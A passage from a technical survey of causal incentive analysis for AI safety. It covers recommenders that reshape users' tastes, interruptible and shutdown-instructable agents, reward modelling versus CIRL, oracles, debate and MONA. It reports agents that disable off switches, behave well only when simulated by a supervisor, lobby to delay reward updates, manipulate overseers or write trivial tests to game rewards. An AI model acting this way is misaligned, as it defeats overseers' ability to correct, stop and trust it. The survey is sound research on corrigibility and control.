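The result depends on the default. With the polarising post as the default, the scores are 0.78 for the polarising post and 0.58 for the apolitical one. The recommender then keeps showing polarising posts, which agitate 80% of users, even though it has no incentive to agitate anyone. More generally, if the default policy shows the polarising post with probability $p$, the scores are

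$$\text{polarising: } 0.30 + 0.48p \qquad\qquad \text{apolitical: } 0.50 + 0.08p$$

They are equal at $p = 0.5$. A company whose existing feed is mostly polarising would therefore keep it that way by using that feed as the default. If the default were the recommender's current policy, training could end with either post, depending on where it began. Farquhar and colleagues require a default that does not depend on the current policy, because otherwise the standard convergence guarantees for training would not apply.

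### What experiments can't reveal

The score of 0.30 combines the opinion from one world with the post from the other. We can still calculate it from ordinary click data because the model assumes that background factors are independent. We only need to know how often apolitical posts leave users calm and how often calm users click on polarising posts. Pearl points out that without such an assumption, we would have to test the same people twice. In the drug example, we would have to give treated patients the aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

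Over several steps, independent background factors no longer guarantee that experiments can determine a path-specific effect. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that, in models with such factors, experiments can't determine the effect if and only if the cause has an open path to some variable $W$, and $W$ has both an open path and a blocked path to the outcome.

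Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival gives an effect that no experiment can determine, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival causes no such problem, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

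The same difficulty arises for a recommender with a longer horizon. Suppose half of users would finish video A, and half would finish the default video B. Finishing a video agitates users and also makes them follow the channel, and they click tomorrow only if they are both agitated and following. The path-specific score of video A combines whether each user would follow the channel if shown A with whether they would be agitated if shown B, so it equals the share of users who would finish both videos. That share is 0.5 if the same people would finish both and 0 if nobody would. No experiment can determine which is true, for the same reason as before.

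In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the next robust state plays the role of $W$, so anything beyond a one-step effect is unidentifiable. (Their restatement of the condition contains a stray "no" that reverses it, but their conclusion is right.) A simulator avoids the problem because its designers can rerun it with the same random numbers. Elsewhere, designers have to approximate how the delicate state would have developed, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

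| Approximation | Assumption about the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would under a trusted policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | It follows a rule that the designers supply | Designers know how it usually changes |
| Fixed state | It stays as it is now | Designers can record it, and it changes little |

All three remove the incentive as long as the assumed value doesn't depend on the agent's action, even if the estimate is inaccurate. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to bad choices, as the polarising default did.

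### Barging past someone to reach an ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
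| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | — |

A standard agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path. An agent trained with a fixed-state objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the short path. That path then has no value, so the agent gains nothing by barging and takes the long path.

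The researchers also scored each agent with a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. This penalty is easy to write for such a simple case, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

| Agent | Behavior | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
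| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path, because it assumes the person's state is fixed and that state is now in the river. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, and an agent that never took the short path would have a lower corrected reward. But the objective also doesn't encourage the agent to help the person out of the water.

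### A recommender that changes its audience

The second experiment reused a simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get articles they like return more often, and users become more interested in any type of article they see. A recommender can therefore get more clicks by matching users' tastes, attracting users who are easy to predict, or making tastes more predictable.

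Each recommender learns from immediate results, with population-based training as the outer loop. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%, which suggests that weak recommenders could not exploit the effect.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to reshape tastes. They changed only the score that the outer loop used to compare recommenders. In the fixed-state version, they scored each recommender as if users still had their initial interests. For the policy baseline, they used the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each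 user type's favorite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

None of the versions stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing users the topics they already like, which in this simulation is enough to strengthen their interest. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The results therefore separate two causes of changing tastes, but only in a simulation whose rules guarantee that both exist.

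Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, *context-swapping*, which trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy at every step. A learner that sacrifices reward now to change its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop is less likely to favor it. In their two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

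Context-swapping failed in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation. It slowed learning at first, so users' interests drifted less. But training on varied audiences also acted as regularisation, which helps a model to generalise, so the recommenders became more accurate and eventually caused more drift. The method also has two structural weaknesses. Because learners return to the same copies after a fixed number of steps, swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge over time, so one copy stops being a good guide to how another would have developed by default.

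### Earlier designs as special cases

Several designs from the previous two sections also replace a delicate state with a value the agent's action can't affect. Farquhar and colleagues interpret them, along with context-swapping, as different choices of that value:

| Design | Delicate state | What replaces its actual development |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Reward function | The present reward function |
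| Counterfactual reward functions | Reward function | The function that a safe policy would have led to |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces approval | The result of a separate sample from the agent's own policy |
| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | The original preferences |
| Context-swapping | Anything the learner could change in its copy | The state of another copy |

Jessica Taylor had proposed the basic idea in 2016, mainly for one-step decisions without a robust state.

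Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as its baseline, so it requires tampering to raise every action's score equally. This condition fails in the numerical recommender, because agitation adds 0.6 to the click probability of a polarising post but only 0.1 to that of an apolitical one. A baseline taken from the recommender's own policy could therefore lead it to recommend either post.

All of these designs also need the delicate state to be stable. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier work had not acknowledged this condition.

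### When side effects do the harm

The condition would fail if, for example, barging also took the agent straight to a half-melted ice cream worth 2. The path-specific agent would then push the person into the river, because 2 is more than the long path's reward of 1 and the person's fall doesn't affect its score. Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game in *Counterfactual control incentives* is a less obvious case, in which a permitted variable carries information about the delicate one.

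No number of harmless examples can prove that a state is stable, because a single harmful example would disprove it. A manipulable state can't be stable under every possible behavior, since some behavior would harm it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as an empirical matter of degree that depends on what the agent is likely to do in pursuit of its permitted goals. A more capable agent may find unusual ways to pursue those goals, so test results for today's agent may not hold for its successor.

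They think stability is most plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems such as political preferences that already withstand competing pressures. The second example is doubtful. In the experiment on X described earlier, switching users to the algorithmic feed changed some of their political opinions. If that change was a side effect of seeking engagement, removing the incentive to change opinions would not have prevented it.

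The method also requires a causal graph that marks the delicate state, and a way to observe that state. Beliefs and preferences are hard to measure, and designers still have to judge which of them a system may try to influence.

A more recent training method, *MONA* (2025, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), does not require marking out a delicate state. It trains an agent to maximise only the current step's reward and an overseer's approval of the current action. The overseer can consider long-term consequences, but the agent gets no credit for what happens later. *MONA* uses the graphical test to show that the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the current reward and approval, and on the state immediately after its action, but not on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have one on all of them.

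A short horizon blocks useful paths through the future as well as harmful ones, so any long-term planning has to come through the overseer's approval. It also does not remove the incentive to influence people within a single step, which a path-specific objective could exclude.

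## Interruption, override and shutdown

An agent that people may need to switch off must act on their instructions and gain nothing by influencing them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three aims for such an agent: to stop when told to, to neither block nor force the stop, and to otherwise do its job well. In incentive terms, designers want the agent to have a response incentive on the stop instruction but no instrumental control incentive on it.

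The two are hard to combine. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, represent shutdown with a path that, for an agent trained on a reward $R$, looks like this:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to R$$

$D_1$ is what the agent does before the person decides, $H$ is the person's instruction, $D_2$ is the agent's reaction, and $S$ is whether the system shuts down. For the agent to have a response incentive on $H$, the instruction must carry information about reward. Designers can arrange this by making the reward depend directly on the instruction, for example by penalizing the agent for running after a stop instruction. Alternatively, the instruction can be evidence about preferences that determine the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent to which neither condition applies. It treats its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference, so an override is only an obstacle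 to that goal.

But once the agent has a reason to react to $H$, the path above runs from its first decision through the instruction to its reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the instruction. The designs below either leave part of this path out of the agent's planning or cancel the path's effect.

Designers may not need to remove the control incentive altogether. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because it might be good for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

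### What a learning rule assumes about overrides

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the action the policy picks always happens. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can represent a supervisor who simulates the agent before letting it act, as well as one who grabs the steering wheel of a self-driving car.

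An agent could avoid overrides by moving to states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling its off switch, or by shaping its policy to look harmless to an inspector. Whether it gains from either depends on how it learns. Each learning rule trains the agent toward a policy that is optimal in some causal model, which may differ from the environment the data came from.

Black-box methods such as evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward. They assume nothing about where reward comes from, so every path from policy to reward affects which policies are kept, including the paths through overrides. These methods can therefore favor both kinds of avoidance.

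Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward received plus the estimated value of the *best* next action. SARSA uses the value of the next action the agent *takes* instead. Writing $s'$ for the next state, $a'$ for the next action and $\gamma$ for the discount on future reward, the two targets are

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad R + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

The first target assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action. If a supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the bad result lowers the estimate for aborting but leaves the estimate for exploiting unchanged. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

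SARSA has two versions when actions can be overridden. In *virtual* SARSA, $a'$ is the action the policy would pick, and the result is the same as for Q-learning. In *empirical* SARSA, $a'$ is the action taken after any override. This version accounts for future overrides but chooses its present action as if it won't be overridden. It can gain by steering away from supervision, but not by disguising its policy.

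Langlois and Everitt tested the rules on a task that an agent can do in a simulation or for real. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the time. The last column below follows from this setup.

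| Learning rule | Chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real task | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose the real task and did it honestly would average 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider the lowest-scoring agents arguably preferable, because their repeated attempts to exploit the flaw make it obvious to the supervisor.

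The experiments also included two gridworlds, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that makes the agent's later moves erratic. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A learning algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the agent, unless designers record the damage differently. If the data contain the moves the agent chose rather than the moves it made after drinking, Q-learning treats the erratic results as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle.

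The same trick can work against designers. If a shutdown appears in the data as a change of state, such as a robot sitting idle without reward, a Q-learning agent has an incentive to avoid it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related objection to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, whose analysis of interruptions Langlois and Everitt generalised. The objection is that Orseau and Armstrong's approach needs a state space that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. Such a state space doesn't easily accommodate an agent that can see its own off switch.

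The convergence proofs apply only to learners that store a separate estimate for each state-action pair and keep experiencing every pair indefinitely. Overrides can prevent learners from experiencing some pairs. Empirical SARSA may also have no stable policy to converge to.

Ignoring modifications is not always good, either. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) uses the same framework for a language model that makes suggestions to a group solving a puzzle. The group reinterprets each suggestion before acting on it, so a suggestion that would be best if people followed it exactly can be counterproductive.

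### Separate diagrams for learning and planning

Q-learning ignores overrides because of how its update rule happens to work. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, set out to build a similar blindness deliberately. People can replace this agent's reward function through an input terminal, including with one that tells it to stop. When they replace it, the agent receives a one-off balancing payment:

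$$V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

Each term is the value of the agent's best plan if that reward function stayed in force forever. If the best plan is worth 20 under the old function and 8 under the new one, the agent receives the difference of 12, so it expects a total of 20 with or without the change.

In Holtman's simulation, the agent runs a car factory and initially gets more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones. After six steps, people decide they want electric cars and update its reward function. The agent can delay the update by building nine cars in a step instead of ten and spending the difference on lobbying. It never lobbied when the balancing term was included. Without the term, it lobbied at almost every lobbying strength Holtman tried, and with enough influence it put off the update permanently.

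Holtman then drew a causal influence diagram of the safe agent and found that it fitted the unsafe one equally well. In both, the agent's action affects the terminal's signal, which affects reward. The safe agent's balancing term cancels this effect numerically, but the diagram doesn't represent numerical cancellation, so the graphical test allows a control incentive for both agents.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, solved this by drawing two diagrams. The first, the *learning world*, contains the real environment and the agent's growing record of observations. The second, the *planning world*, is a model the agent builds from what it has learned. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real environment.

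Designers can now edit the planning world. Holtman edits it so that all rewards depend on the terminal's present signal, as in the earlier designs that ignore later changes to the reward function. The agent behaves the same as the one with the balancing term, but the diagram now shows that later signals have no path to reward. Suppose the agent can either make ten paperclips or enter a new reward function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step. It would enter the new function if later signals counted, but with the edited planning world it makes paperclips.

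Similarly, pressing a stop button forces the agent to do nothing in the real world but has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to guard the button. The agent doesn't need a response incentive to obey, because a mechanism outside its planning makes it stop.

Some indirect incentives remain. An agent that plans to threaten people into making paperclips may find that its threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, so Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap nearby.

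Planning as if there will be no updates can also waste resources. In one simulation, the car factory stopped production to build extra equipment for petrol cars just before the update, and never used it.

In a further simulation, people conclude that the terminal is broken if the factory keeps making petrol cars after the update, and they disable the petrol equipment by force. The real agent would obey the update, but it plans as if it won't, so it expects people to disable the equipment. Delaying the update would delay this, so the agent again lobbied at intermediate lobbying strengths. The diagram correctly shows no path from the signal itself to reward, but the people who send the signal are still part of the world in which the agent plans.

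### Why obedience is not enough

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −3 to the other half, and that shutting it down is worth 0. If the chatbot is honest and obedient, the users it harms ask it to stop, and average utility is 0.5. If it hides the harm, nobody asks it to stop, so it never disobeys anyone, but average utility is −1.

Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions to obedience. Let $U$ be the person's utility, with zero as a neutral level, and let $H = 0$ and $S = 0$ stand for a request to shut down and an actual shutdown. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets all three:

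- **Obedience:** the system would shut down if the person asked, $P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$. This includes any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down would not leave the person below the neutral level on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

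Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. If the chatbot arranges things so that every user loses 10 when it is shut down, a fully informed user who loses 3 by continuing has no reason to stop it. Obedience and vigilance both hold, but average utility is again −1.

The three conditions together guarantee that expected utility is not negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The outcome is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has non-negative expected utility.

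An agent could provide the same guarantee without taking instructions, by working out when people would want it to stop. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. Users get the outcome they originally wanted. But if they come to care only about having their instructions followed, their utility is −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had been shut down.

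| Property | What the agent does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Obeys any request to stop, ensures vigilance and is cautious | Non-negative expected utility, and control if the person's values change |
| Weak shutdown instructability | The same, but obeys only the requests that people actually make | Non-negative expected utility |
| Shutdown alignment with caution | Stops when needed, whatever people ask | Non-negative expected utility |

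The guarantee of control is the theorem that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the person's values and behavior that leaves them vigilant. Obedience therefore has to cover requests that nobody currently makes.

In one respect, these definitions are weaker than *corrigibility*, the broader aim that Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible agent does not *try* to manipulate people, whereas shutdown instructability concerns only an agent's behavior and the results. A shutdown-instructable agent might manipulate people into giving it more computing power if it also cured cancer, as long as the net effect was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue. But evaluators can test for shutdown instructability without knowing the agent's intentions.

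Carey and Everitt used their definitions to assess indifference methods like Holtman's. *Utility indifference* makes the agent choose its first action as if no stop instruction will come. It has no reason to influence the instruction, but no reason to prepare for it either, so it may create other agents that won't stop. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)]$$

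where $R^N$ rewards the normal task and $R^S$ penalises failure to shut down. The agent prepares for both instructions, but its actions can't change how much each one counts. This is a path-specific objective that blocks $D_1 \to H$.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's models, manipulating the overseer raises the agent's reward for its normal task, so both kinds of agent do it. They then obey perfectly, but some people who want a shutdown no longer ask for one, and average utility falls to −1/4. Removing a control incentive does not prevent this manipulation, because it is a side effect.

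Carey and Everitt also propose maximising reward subject to the three conditions. This works whenever some policy satisfies them, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility, and designers who knew that utility could simply have the system maximise it. Approximations might help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. It is an open question whether these come close enough, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

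*Corrigibility Transformation* instead uses rewards based on predictions to modify the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. The method applies to any starting goal and does not require the agent to leave itself out of its model of the world.

Even if a system obeys shutdown commands, someone has to define what shutdown means. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and may not stop its work if it has already handed that work to other agents.

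## Alignment proposals compared through their diagrams

Proposals for making AI systems safe are often hard to compare because they use different vocabularies. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares several leading proposals by drawing each one as a causal influence diagram. Some of the proposals concern agents that act repeatedly in an environment, as in current-reward-function optimisation, while others concern systems that only answer questions. The diagrams show what each system controls, what it observes and what determines its reward, but leave out the training algorithm and the task.

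### Learning what people want

Reward modelling trains a second model on human feedback, such as ratings or choices between two outputs, and uses that model's scores as the agent's reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an agent act in a shared environment and try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows the reward, so the agent has to infer it from what the person does.

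Let $\Theta_H$ stand for the person's preferences and $D_t$ for the feedback at time $t$. The rewards in reward modelling and in CIRL are, respectively,

$$R_t = M(S_t \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_H)$$

where $M$ is the reward model after training on the feedback so far. The diagrams differ accordingly:

| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Path from preferences to reward | preferences → feedback → reward | preferences → reward |
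| What the person's behavior affects | Later rewards | The next state, and what the agent knows |
| Does the agent see its reward? | Yes | No, not even at the end |

People give feedback on what they have seen the agent do, so the reward modelling diagram contains the path $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. In CIRL, the person's reaction gives the agent evidence about the reward but doesn't produce it, and no arrow leads from the agent to the person's preferences.

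Suppose a cleaning robot can either remove dust or sweep it under a rug. Its owner dislikes dust anywhere but can see only the open floor, so the owner rates the room as clean in both cases. A reward model that learns from these ratings scores both actions equally, so the robot will hide the dust if that is slightly easier. Under CIRL, hidden dust still lowers the reward. A robot that knows its owner can't see under the rug will not take a satisfied reaction as evidence that hidden dust is acceptable.

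This protection depends on the robot's model of its owner. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner can see under the rug, it will conclude that the owner doesn't mind hidden dust. CIRL also leaves some incentive to influence people, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to A^H_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $A^H_2$ is the person's action. Through this path, the robot could hand the owner a broom, but it could also pressure the owner to sweep. As with direct learning, the agent may also have an incentive to make people's behavior more informative.

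Companies routinely use human preferences to improve their models. Anthropic, for example, engages workers who do this through "preference selection", according to its *Claude Opus 5 system card* (July 2026). CIRL is still a research topic, often studied under the name "assistance games". Earlier experiments used small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80% and the person placed or broke only 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

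A standard reinforcement learning method did much worse on the same task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by training a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then planning with those predictions. They could calculate the true reward because they had chosen each goal from a collection of houses, but nobody has such a collection for most of what people want from an assistant. In theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version of the assistance game in which the person and assistant interact repeatedly.

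### Forecasts that make themselves true

In supervised question-answering, as with the grade predictor, the diagram has no arrow from the system's answer to the correct label. Calling a cat a dog doesn't change the animal in the picture, so the system can do better only by answering correctly. After this training, the system still answers as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if people now act on them.

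The diagram changes if training uses outcomes that the system's published answers have already affected. It then contains the path

answer → outcome → reward

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The probability of this is 10% if nobody hears a forecast, and it stays at 10% if the forecast is survival. But investors trust the forecaster, so a forecast of collapse makes them withdraw their money, which raises the probability to 95%. The forecaster scores 1 for a correct forecast and −1 for a wrong one.

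| Forecast | Expected reward if investors read it | Expected reward if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Survival | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A forecaster that maximises its reward on published answers predicts the collapse of a company that would probably have survived, and the forecast ruins it. If investors instead behaved as they would have after a forecast of survival, the reward for the same forecast would fall from 0.90 to −0.80. The forecaster therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the share price.

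In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong proposed the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. It maximises the reward it would get if nobody read its answer. Its diagram is a twin network in which the answer affects the actual outcome, but the reward depends on the hypothetical outcome where the answer goes unread. This removes the path from the answer through the outcome to the reward, and the forecaster predicts survival.

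*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows how to train such a system with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to it. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from answer to outcome, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. If people read 90% of the answers, a forecast of survival has an expected reward of 0.08 and a forecast of collapse −0.08, so the system still has an incentive to forecast survival. However, only one answer in ten provides any training signal.

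Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes "the wrong world", because whoever asked the question will read the answer. This does little harm in the share example, since a forecast of survival doesn't change the odds. But if an oracle predicts that hospitals will run out of beds and the hospitals respond by adding more, the forecast turns out wrong, even though it was useful as a warning.

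An oracle that accounts for its own influence faces a different problem, because several answers may each come true if it gives them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Either 10% or 90% would be correct if the oracle announced it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive system could in effect choose which of these answers to make true.

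Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on the whole set or any part of it. In a numerical version of the startup example, this set includes 10% but not 90%, because the startup's chance with no forecast is 40% and reactions from that starting point lead downwards. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling answer reports the whole range from 10% to 90%, which is impartial but gives the founder very little information.

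*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose diagram keeps the arrow from answer to outcome but blocks the path from outcome back to training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published answers may not influence its training or the choice of which version to deploy. It can still predict what would happen if it published a particular forecast. Separate code selects what to release, using written criteria that people can audit.

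Outcomes that the predictor has affected may enter the dataset for a later training run, so its answers can still influence its successors, but nothing within each run rewards a predictor for doing this. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and training does not favor them. Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments for both conditions.

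### Questions nobody can check

Some answers take too long to test. Nobody can wait 100 years to reward a system for good advice on climate policy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers, and a person's verdict decides which of them gets the reward. Each debater's diagram contains the path

statements → verdict → reward

The diagram for debate has no node for whether the winning answer is true, so it shows an incentive to persuade the judge. The proposal relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, but the diagram can't show whether it is. Experiments test this by comparing how often the judge is right in debate and in "consultancy", where one system argues unopposed for a randomly assigned answer.

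Most of the theory of debate is about when an honest debater can win. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the original result that, with optimal play, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that computers can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But real debaters may not play optimally, and a dishonest one can make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a protocol that should avoid this, provided that small changes in the probabilities used along the way don't affect the result. Otherwise the protocol gives no answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees for the same kind of problem, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus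 on learning.

Google DeepMind also favors debate as a research direction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers are more hopeful about using debate to improve supervision than about controlling how a model generalizes from weak supervision.

In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an existing system answers those, and the person combines the results into an approximate answer. Training rewards a stronger system for matching this answer, and that system then helps with the next round. The diagram has the same shape as supervised question-answering, with the approximate answer as the label. The new system can't influence its label, so it has no incentive to make false answers come true. But it gets full reward for reproducing the person's mistakes, and a diagram of one round doesn't show how those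 mistakes might build up. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) still lists amplification among the proposed methods, although the earlier experiments it reviews are about debate.

Eric Drexler's *comprehensive AI services* is an account of how powerful AI might arise from many specialised services that use one another's outputs. Its diagram gives each service its own decision and utility nodes. Each service may have a harmless short-term objective, but the diagram has no utility node for the collection, so it can't show what the services might cause together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) develops Drexler's idea, arguing that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents.

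### Drawing the same proposal differently

Even an accurate diagram reflects a modeller's choices, and some of them affect which incentives are visible.

Merging nodes can hide an incentive to tamper with the reward function. If the state node includes the reward function, the tampering path $A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$ becomes $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, which looks just like the intended way to earn reward. The merged diagram is still accurate, and the graphical test still allows an incentive to control the state, but a reader has no reason to suspect tampering.

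Everitt and colleagues left the reward model itself out of their reward modelling diagram to keep it simple. They couldn't leave out the person's preferences, because these explain why one piece of feedback is informative about another. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does give the reward model's estimate its own node:

response → surface features → estimated preference ← unobserved factors → true preference

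The surface features include length, bullet points and a confident tone. This graph shows how a model can raise its score without giving people what they want. But it has no directed path from the response to the true preference, so taken literally it implies that no response could serve people better than any other. A graph of a useful assistant would also need that path.

A modeller also decides which systems count as agents. In amplification and in versions of reward modelling where earlier systems help judge later ones, Everitt and colleagues treated the helpers as part of the environment. Drawing them as agents made the diagrams more complicated without adding much insight, though it would have shown any incentives the helpers have.

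Even the main system's utility can be a convenient fiction. A system that has finished training may receive no reward, yet still act as if it were pursuing the reward from training. Everitt and colleagues consider the fiction justified if it predicts the system's behavior. The diagrams also assume a rational agent, so they don't show mistakes caused by limited computing power or by inputs designed to fool the system. An image classifier has the same diagram whether or not a few altered pixels can make it mistake a cat for a dog.

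### Newer proposals

Later authors still draw proposals this way, though not always with the same notation. Holtman also used paired learning and planning diagrams to define a counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues used structural causal models without decision or utility nodes. *MONA*, in which an overseer's approval replaces later rewards, shows its diagram next to one for ordinary reinforcement learning.

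In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded valid, correct tests, regardless of how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so trivial code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

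This protection requires the overseer to judge an action by its expected consequences, without waiting to see what happens. If approval depends on the actual outcome, the diagram gains a path from the action through later states to approval, and the researchers found that the agent could again learn to exploit its reward over several steps. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

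## Several agents: multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games

Debate, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and comprehensive AI services all involve several decision-makers. The incentive tests described so far allow for only one agent and treat everyone else as part of its environment. This works if the others behave in a fixed way, but if they are also optimising, they can change their policies when the first agent's design changes.

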